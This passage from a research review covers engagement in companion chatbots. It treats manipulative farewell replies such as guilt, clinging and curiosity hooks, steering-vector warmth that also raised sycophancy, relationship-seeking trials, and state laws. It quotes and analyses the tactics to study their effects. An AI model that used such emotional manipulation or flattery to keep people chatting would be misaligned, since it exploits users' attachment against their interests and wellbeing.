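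In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended with one of these replies or a plainer farewell, then rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| One more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
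| Pressing for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Needing the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

Harvard Gazette's *'I exist solely for you, remember?'* (2025) reports that such tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. That figure is large because people who got a neutral farewell sent almost nothing afterward. The most effective reply kept people in the chat for less than a minute and a half longer.

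That reply worked by making people curious. In a sample of people who wrote back to it, everyone showed some interest in what else Jessie had to say. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words that the other replies produced, but not the extra time, which fits people sending a short retort and then leaving. When Jessie claimed to exist only for the user, one participant replied that Jessie was about to stop existing.

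Enjoyment did not explain any of the effects. Another experiment, with 1,160 people, compared the curiosity reply with a neutral farewell after either 5 or 15 minutes of chat. Participants rated their curiosity at about 68 out of 100 after the curiosity reply and 51 after the neutral one, but they expected to enjoy continuing the chat about as much in both cases. Chatting for longer made no detectable difference, so the tactic doesn't seem to depend on an established relationship.

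The curiosity reply also didn't raise people's intention to quit the app, although they rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell. In Karpas (2026), *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, De Freitas argues that people are poor at noticing this kind of manipulation. The data support a slightly weaker claim, because participants did notice something.

A bigger limitation is that participants in the experiment didn't choose when to leave. Someone who has finished a paid task and has nowhere to be may happily ask what Jessie wanted to say. Theo's user might be trying to get to sleep, in which case the same hook could do her more harm or simply fail.

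### Turns, farewells and messages that come first

In some ways, a conversation should be easier to leave than a feed. With autoplay, the next clip starts unless the baker stops it, which makes the feed more moreish, in Kleinberg and colleagues' terms. Theo's user has to write something before the conversation can continue, so her reflective self can intervene at every turn.

Unlike a feed, Theo can end each reply by asking her a question, and leaving it unanswered feels rude. De Freitas and colleagues examined 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In 75% of them, people repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they were polite about it. One participant whom Jessie had "grabbed" offered to come back after eight that evening. Karpas compares companion chatbots to the Tamagotchi, a 1996 toy whose owners felt obliged to feed a digital creature they knew wasn't alive.

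*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) applies a related two-selves model to chatbots, in which the reflective self decides whether to start a conversation and the impulsive self determines how long it lasts. In one example, a therapy chatbot prolongs conversations by validating the user, which delays her progress.

She can teach the system to offer something more useful by refusing validating conversations, but she has to refuse often. If validating conversations average 20 minutes and useful ones average 10, the system gains more from offering useful ones only if she accepts fewer than half of the validating ones. By refusing, she gives up some comfort now for better conversations later, so only a user who looks far enough ahead will do it. Shirali shows that even a small extra signal, such as a button for showing disinterest, greatly reduces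 how far ahead she must look.

A companion can also start the next session. When Theo asks on Thursday how the review went, his user hasn't decided to open the app. Kleinberg and colleagues discuss a similar case in feeds, where a friend shares a clip through another platform and the viewer never gets to decide whether to visit. In the example above, the baker avoids the app at p = 0.95 because she expects a net loss of 9. If a shared clip draws her in anyway, she watches 29 clips and loses 9 on average.

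Theo's message could work the same way, though she can leave it unread, and she may be glad that he remembered. A video app can send notifications too, but it can't easily mention her review. The farewell study covered only replies within a session, so it doesn't show how much these later messages add to use. A company could measure this by turning the messages off for a random half of its users and comparing how often each half opened the app unprompted.

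### Delayed exits and later wants

The farewell experiments show that a companion's reply to a goodbye can keep people from leaving right away. They followed people for at most ten minutes after the goodbye and did not measure whether participants later wanted to talk to Jessie more. The findings on intention to quit came from people who had read about an imaginary app.

Even so, delayed exits could train a chatbot to keep users talking after they say goodbye, even if they don't want that. The curiosity reply drew 3.6 messages on average, so it would often have passed Chai's test of two further messages, while a neutral farewell would usually have failed. An irritated user who wrote twice to insist that she was leaving would also have counted as a success.

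Over many evenings, she might come to like being missed and find a plain goodnight cold. Or she might learn that saying goodbye to Theo takes ten minutes and open the app less often, as the reflective self in the model would. Chai's results give some support to the second possibility, because the reward model that lengthened conversations the most also raised retention the least, though nobody knows whether farewells contributed to this.

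To test this, researchers could randomly assign users to clinging or neutral farewells for a month, then give everyone neutral ones and see whether the two groups still behaved differently. The four-week trial of relationship-seeking chatbots measured sadness at parting but did not vary farewells in this way.

### What the law requires

California's Senate Bill 243 has been in force since January 2026. According to the text in ETO AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*, when companies that offer companion chatbots know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human.

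An earlier version went further, requiring reminders for all users and reasonable steps against encouraging more use, according to a summary by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. *The Rest of the West*, from FPF, a nonprofit that studies data protection, points out that the final law has no such limits on engagement. FPF also notes that the law applies to "continuing" interactions without specifying whether a short pause restarts the countdown to the next reminder.

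Other states have since passed similar laws, some of which restrict what the chatbot may write.

| State | Periodic reminder | Limits on keeping minors engaged |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 243) | Break and "not human", every three hours, for known minors | None |
| Oregon (from 2027) | Break, every three hours, for known or suspected minors | No simulated emotional dependence; limits on rewards for use |
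| Washington (from 2027) | "Not human" only, hourly for minors and every three hours for adults | No discouraging breaks; no prompts to return for companionship |
| New York | "Not human" only, every three hours, for everyone | From 2027, no flattery or emotional appeals |

MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists 11 states that require periodic reminders that the user is talking to an AI. Not all of these reminders prompt the user to take a break.

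ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that New York's governor signed the restrictions for minors in October. A summary of the bill by the law firm Fox Rothschild lists emotional appeals among the banned outputs. That would probably cover a character who begs a child to stay, but less clearly one who merely has one more thing to say, which was the most effective tactic in the experiments. Washington's ban on discouraging breaks seems more likely to cover that tactic.

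*California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that California added time limits on minors' use of chatbots in September. Under a law signed the same day, social media companies must bar under-16s unless they switch off features such as autoplay and endless scrolling for them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that the law defines addictive features so broadly that it amounts to a ban on social media for that age group.

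### Whether reminders help people leave

Kleinberg and colleagues' model predicts that break reminders help when content is very moreish and are a slight nuisance otherwise. Suppose every tenth item in the baker's feed is a reminder that has no value to her, never hooks her and doesn't change her appetite for clips. When the clips are very moreish (p = 0.9), the reminders cut her average session from 19 items to about 15 and raise her net benefit from 1 to 4.6. At p = 0.1, her session lengthens slightly and her net benefit falls from 9.9 to 8.8, because the reminders only interrupt clips she wanted.

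This prediction concerns frequent reminders and has no data behind it. If each clip lasts a minute, even the 19-clip session ends long before a three-hour reminder would appear. Many of the chats on Chai's app were short too, and the manipulative farewells in the audit came after only four exchanges. A three-hour reminder can appear only in the longest sessions, though those may be the ones that worry parents and lawmakers most.

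Reminding people that the chatbot isn't human may add little. Michal Luria, a researcher at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Karpas that almost all users already know this and that knowing it doesn't change how they respond.

The farewell experiment gives some indirect evidence about prompts to leave. Participants saw a pop-up saying their time was up. Those who then got a neutral farewell stayed an average of only 16 seconds, while those whose chatbot hinted at something left unsaid stayed six times as long. The effect of a break reminder may therefore depend on what the chatbot is allowed to write immediately afterwards, which Washington's law restricts for minors and SB 243 does not. These participants had finished a paid task, though, so a teenager in the middle of a chat with Theo might well ignore the same pop-up.

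## A four-week trial of relationship-seeking chatbots

Most studies assume or do not measure the second link of the loop, in which exposure changes what a person wants. Kirk and colleagues came closest to measuring it for companion chatbots. They randomly assigned people to chatbots of differing warmth for a month, and asked everyone the same question before and after about their desire to seek companionship, social interaction or emotional support from AI. The feed experiments had no common test of this kind.

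### A dial for warmth

The researchers wanted chatbots that differed mainly in relationship-seeking, their term for how hard a chatbot tries to befriend people. A highly relationship-seeking chatbot jokes, expresses emotions, describes experiences it can't have had, shares more about itself over time and shows interest in the user's life.

A developer can get this behaviour by instructing a model to be friendly, but then a user can undo it by asking for something else. In simulated conversations, a request to be less friendly cut the relationship-seeking scores of instructed models by about 4 points on a ten-point scale. Kirk and colleagues therefore used a steering vector. A language model converts the conversation into long lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers, each of which recalculates them, before it picks the next word. A steering vector is one more list, v, which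 the researchers add partway through:

new numbers = old numbers + λv.

To find v, they collected thousands of pairs of replies, one warm and one formal. They adjusted v until adding it made the warm replies more likely and subtracting it made the formal ones more likely. The multiplier λ sets how much of v is added, or subtracted if λ is negative. The trials used λ values of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, with 0 leaving the model's behavior unchanged. The model was Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, on which Meta also built its characters. In a check with 297 people, relationship-seeking rose steadily with λ, while the replies stayed about equally coherent.

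Below, "warm" means the two positive settings and "cold" means the two negative ones. The vector changed the model's sycophancy as well as its friendliness. In a benchmark that went slightly beyond the trial's range, the model's sycophancy score rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5. Some of the results below may therefore be due to the model agreeing more with users.

### The two trials

In the main trial, 2,028 adults chosen to match the UK population talked to their chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of the five settings. They also randomly assigned the topic, which was either emotional and personal matters or British policy debates, and whether the chatbot could draw on the person's earlier chats.

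In a second trial, 1,506 people from the same pool had a single conversation and answered the closing questions a month later. Nearly nine in ten people finished each trial. Participants were not randomly assigned to one trial or the other, so comparisons between the two are weaker evidence than comparisons within either one.

The table gives the main results from the daily trial, in points on scales from 0 to 100. "n.s." marks differences that the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

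| Measure | Warm compared with cold | Emotional compared with political topics |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | +0.6 (n.s.) |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 | +2.1 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (n.s.) | −4.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | +1.9 (n.s.) |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Reliance | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort with sharing personal information | +2.5 | +6.7 |
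| Desire for AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.4 |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend, not a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |

### The warm chatbots lost most of their lead

After the first conversation, people rated the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points.

Habituation explains only part of the narrowing gap between ratings of the warm and cold chatbots. Ratings of the warm chatbots fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points over the month. Ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19 points per session, or between 3 and 4 points. Slightly more than half of the narrowing therefore came from people growing to like a chatbot that didn't try to be their friend. Ratings of helpfulness did not converge in this way, so people don't seem simply to have found the cold chatbots more useful with practice.

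The effects of emotional topics followed a similar course. These topics made the chatbot 3.9 points more likeable and 2.6 points more engaging in the first session, but the advantages wore off. Helpfulness fell even faster. On average, a month of talking about feelings ended up no more engaging than a month of talking about policy.

People felt about 3 points better after talking to a warm chatbot than after talking to a cold one, but this effect also shrank from session to session.

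Kirk and colleagues note that the ratings developers collect for training usually cover single replies or short conversations, when warmth is most appealing. A company that compared the two kinds of chatbot after one session would have measured a lead for the relationship-seeking kind nearly three times as large as its lead after a month. OpenAI's A/B test of its April 2025 update may have had the same weakness.

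### Sadness at parting

As a measure of attachment, the researchers asked people each week how sad they felt when their conversations ended. People with warm chatbots were 6 points sadder than people with cold ones. Sadness also increased by about 2 points a week across all conditions, and somewhat faster with the warm chatbots.

Most of that increase came in the last week, when people were about to lose their chatbot. Someone may feel sadder at a final goodbye than at an ordinary one without having grown any fonder of the chatbot. The difference between the warm and cold chatbots is better evidence of attachment than the upward trend, because everyone faced the same ending.

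In a good friendship, excitement fades while the sense of being understood deepens. In this trial both faded, with the sense of being understood falling by 1.7 points a week overall and faster with the warm chatbots. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week experiment on agreeable chatbots, however, people felt more understood over time. Those participants talked about personal matters every other day, whereas Kirk and colleagues' participants talked to their chatbots every weekday, and half of them discussed policy. Either difference might explain the conflicting results, but nobody has tested which.

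At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time but earned no extra pay. In the daily trial, 44% chose to say goodbye, compared with 28% after a single conversation.

Whether participants said goodbye to the chatbot was the main test of attachment that didn't depend on self-report, and the results were mixed. Participants said goodbye most often at the moderately warm setting, but the warm chatbots as a group did not differ reliably from the cold ones, because many people also said goodbye to the coldest. Kirk and colleagues suspect that people were curious about how such a formal system would respond. At the coldest setting, 16% of those who said goodbye felt worse about the chatbot afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other settings.

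### What people wanted afterwards

After a month, people who had used warm chatbots wanted AI companionship more than people who had used cold ones, by 5.8 points (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 8.5), adjusting for how much they had wanted it at the start. In the single-conversation trial, warmth made no detectable difference a month later, so repeated exposure seems to have been necessary to change what people wanted.

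Because participants were randomly assigned to chatbots, this counts as a preference shift. The month of use may have created or strengthened a taste for artificial company, or people may have discovered that a chatbot could be pleasant company, which they would have welcomed all along had they known. In the second case, their underlying tastes need not have changed.

Neither explanation would make this preference amplification, because the chatbots kept the same setting whatever the user did. But the trial does allow a related check of whether warmth had a stronger effect on people who were already inclined towards it. If it did, enthusiasts should have reacted more strongly than sceptics to a warm chatbot that discussed emotional topics. Kirk and colleagues ran 104 tests of whether people's characteristics changed their response to this combination, and none was statistically significant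 after correction for the number of tests. Such tests need very large samples, so they could have missed a modest difference.

People's responses differed in ways that had little to do with the type of chatbot. Heavy AI users were 11 points sadder at parting than people who had rarely or never used AI, and their desire for future AI companionship was 20 points higher. People with poorer social health at the start found the chatbots less engaging but wanted more AI companionship afterwards.

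### Liking and wanting need separate scores

With the warm chatbots, participants' enjoyment declined while their sadness at parting and desire for AI companionship increased. Kirk and colleagues argue that this resembles, in a much milder form, how liking and wanting can diverge in addiction, as when a gambler becomes keener to play while enjoying it less.

Facebook's model can't represent this, because it gives each user a single score for each kind of video. Suppose Theo's user rates her chats at 70 in the first week and 67 in the fourth, while her sadness at saying goodnight rises from 40 to 46. If a single number represents her taste for Theo, an increase wrongly predicts better ratings. Reversing the sign of the drift, as for habituation, would fit her ratings but wrongly predict less sadness. The model needs at least two numbers for her, which drift in opposite directions.

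Liking and wanting could also diverge in a company's logs. A thumbs-up probably reflects liking, while a return visit probably reflects wanting, along with habit and having nothing better to do. Chai's results for conversation length and retention showed that different signals can favour different chatbots.

The split between liking and wanting is less pronounced in individuals than the averages suggest. Kirk and colleagues estimated whether each person's liking and wanting rose or fell over the month, measuring wanting by sadness at parting.

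| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 44.8% | 12.7% |
| Liking fell | 23.4% | 19.1% |

The largest group of participants came to both like and want their chatbot more. Overall, more than half came to like it more. Another 23.4% wanted it more but liked it less, showing what the researchers call signals of dependency.

Warm chatbots made this pattern more common. There was one extra case for every 20 people who used a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, and one for every 12 who discussed emotional topics with a warm chatbot instead of politics with a cold one. The published odds ratios imply that, in the second comparison, the pattern affected roughly 27% of people with the warm chatbot and 19% with the cold one, so it was fairly common even among the latter. The classification counts only the direction of change, so even a tiny increase in sadness in the final week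 counted as a rise in wanting.

### A moderate dose had the most effect

Ratings, attachment and the desire for future companionship were highest around λ = 0.5 and lower at λ = 1, the warmest setting. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the uncanny valley, the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. A chatbot that gushes or reminisces about a childhood may remind people that it is a machine.

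The language model's ability to write ever more intense replies is less worrying if those replies put people off, and a company that tracked engagement would notice and turn the warmth down. But the setting people liked best also made them the most attached, so a company trying only to please its users would end up choosing it without wanting to make anyone dependent.

The researchers also scored 100 ordinary assistants released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median model from 2025 matched a setting of λ = 0.28. Based on the vector's measured strength, reaching 0.5 would be a rise of about half a point, or about six months of growth at that rate, though different graders scored the two scales.

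### Memory did little, and intimate topics did a lot

Giving the chatbot access to earlier chats had no detectable effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found it. But 84% of those whose chatbot had a memory thought the chatbot was personalised, compared with 33% of the rest. Memory also made people see the chatbot as slightly more of a friend, by 3 points.

The effect of personalisation was smaller than experience with feeds would suggest. Facebook users spent about a fifth less time on the platform when a chronological feed replaced the personalised one. A recommender has learned from millions of people which choices hold attention, whereas the chatbot in the trial had only a person's past conversations to draw on and hadn't been trained to use them to bring that person back. People may also have mistaken warmth for personalisation, since they rated warm chatbots 9 points more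 personalised whether or not they were.

The trial also fixed how often people talked to the chatbots. A chatbot's memory may have most of its effect between conversations, such as when Theo asks how the review went. Ratings taken right after an assigned session would not capture that effect.

The assigned topic had a much larger effect than memory. Reliance in this study means wanting to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions, following its advice or using information from it. People assigned emotional topics scored 7 points higher on reliance than people assigned political topics in the first week, and 10 points higher in the fourth. The gap in comfort with sharing personal information also grew, from 4 points to 9.

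Part of this follows from the topics themselves. Someone who has spent ten minutes discussing a quarrel with her sister can act on the advice that evening, which is harder after a discussion of housing policy. But everyone answered the same question about future AI companionship, and emotional topics raised that score too, by 7.4 points, at least as much as the chatbot's warmth did. A company could therefore increase demand for companionship by having a chatbot ask about people's lives, without changing its personality.

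People shared a good deal with every version. Their average comfort with sharing personal information was 68 out of 100, well above the averages for the other measures of attachment. This matters for training as well as privacy, because such disclosures would let a chatbot identify which users reward bad advice.

### No measurable benefit to health

If people want more of something because it does them good, there is less to worry about. Kirk and colleagues measured depression, anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness and social connection before and after the month, and combined them into scores for emotional and social health. Neither score differed between users of warm and cold chatbots. The confidence intervals rule out differences much larger than a tenth of a standard deviation in either direction.

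People assigned emotional conversations ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than people assigned political ones, by 0.09 standard deviations. Compared with participants in the single-conversation trial, however, the emotional group was no worse off and the political group was better off. The researchers therefore describe emotional conversations as a missed opportunity rather than a direct harm. That interpretation depends on comparing the two trials, and participants were not randomly assigned between them.

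A month of using warm chatbots also raised people's ratings of how conscious AI seems by 11 points and of whether it really is conscious by 5, though most still thought it was not. A single warm conversation had no such effect a month later. These beliefs might help sustain wanting, since it is easier to miss somebody than something, but the study did not test this.

### Other month-long trials

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier trial of about the same length, run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to a more expressive one, and to have conversations that were personal, impersonal or on any subject.

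People talked longest to the expressive voice, at 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text, so a more human manner evidently increased use. But average use stayed close to the required five minutes and hardly changed over the four weeks, so there is no sign that exposure made people want to talk to the chatbots more.

Those who used the chatbot most ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after adjusting for their scores at the start. Nobody assigned them to heavy use, so it could be either a cause or an effect of these problems, because a person having a bad month may well talk to ChatGPT more.

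The effects of the assigned conditions are less clear. Fang and colleagues report that people with voice chatbots were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, and that personal conversations led to slightly more loneliness but less dependence than open-ended ones. These results adjust for how long people talked. Because the conditions themselves changed how long people talked, the adjustment can create differences that random assignment would not have produced. Another version of the paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports no significant effects of the conditions. The finding on personal conversations is therefore weak evidence against Kirk and colleagues' result on emotional topics. The two results also rest on different measures. Dependence in Fang and colleagues' trial included distress at separation, which emotional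 topics did not reliably increase in Kirk and colleagues' trial.

The trial's average results may hide effects on the people who matter most. A companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), used automated classifiers to search more than 3 million conversations for signs of emotion, such as affectionate language or requests for support. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of these signs. A trial of 2,000 ordinary adults will contain few such people.

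Neither month-long trial randomly assigned anyone to go without a chatbot, so their results don't show what would happen without one. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day. The two-week group became less lonely, by 0.10 standard deviations, and saw more people in person. Their mood and general wellbeing did not change. Some described asking relatives or colleagues for things they would normally have asked ChatGPT.

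The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after the experiment. By then the two-week group also reported using AI less than the others, which might mean that a break makes people want to use it less. But there was no significant difference in the usage records that participants shared. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26%, compared with 14%), and everyone knew which group they were in. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, so the study is better evidence about assistants displacing human company than about companion chatbots.

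*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a smaller trial that did compare a companion with another pastime. Researchers had 183 people either chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for three weeks. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. At a follow-up four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. Any pleasant daily routine may therefore produce some of what looks like a growing need for a companion.

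### Attachment and addiction in the strict sense

*Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a December 2026 review led by Onour Impram of Marmara University and Attila Szabo of Széchenyi István University. They examined 12 studies of robots and chatbots and concluded that none showed true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. The review is not exhaustive and its original search records no longer exist, so it is better read as an argument about definitions than as a count of the evidence.

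In attachment theory, a person who is attached to someone wants to stay close to them, turns to them in distress, draws on them for the confidence to explore the world, and suffers when they are apart. Kirk and colleagues measured separation distress directly and support-seeking indirectly, through reliance. They did not test whether a chatbot made people more confident elsewhere in life. "Attachment" in their paper therefore covers only part of what psychologists mean by the word.

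Problematic use means losing control of a habit, letting it crowd out other things, or carrying on despite harm. The trial could hardly have detected any of these, because the researchers decided how often people talked. The "dependency" group consists of people for whom one measure trended up while another trended down. The scoping review *Addicted, attached, or just delegating* points out that there is also no official diagnosis for them to meet. But a change in what people want can feed the loop without being a disorder. If a million users each want Theo slightly more than they did last month, the company's figures will go up.

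### A chatbot that never learned from its users

Kirk and colleagues paid their participants and scheduled the conversations, so someone who had tired of her chatbot by the tenth session still had ten more to complete. Outside a study, she might have deleted the app instead of using it until the final week and feeling sad about losing it. But a person free to talk for three hours a night might also become far more attached than one limited to ten minutes. The researchers are unsure whether people would keep using the colder chatbots if nobody paid them to.

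The trial lacked the third link entirely. Each chatbot kept the same setting for the whole month, regardless of what its user told it or thought of it, and nobody trained a new version on the ratings.

If someone had done so, the outcome would have depended on which data they used. A company that trained on ratings from first conversations would choose a moderately warm chatbot and have no reason to reconsider. If it kept collecting ratings from the same people, it would find that the advantage of warmth shrank by more than half within a month, and it might let its chatbot become less warm. A company that trained on how much people missed the chatbot would have more reason to make it warm in the fourth week than in the first.
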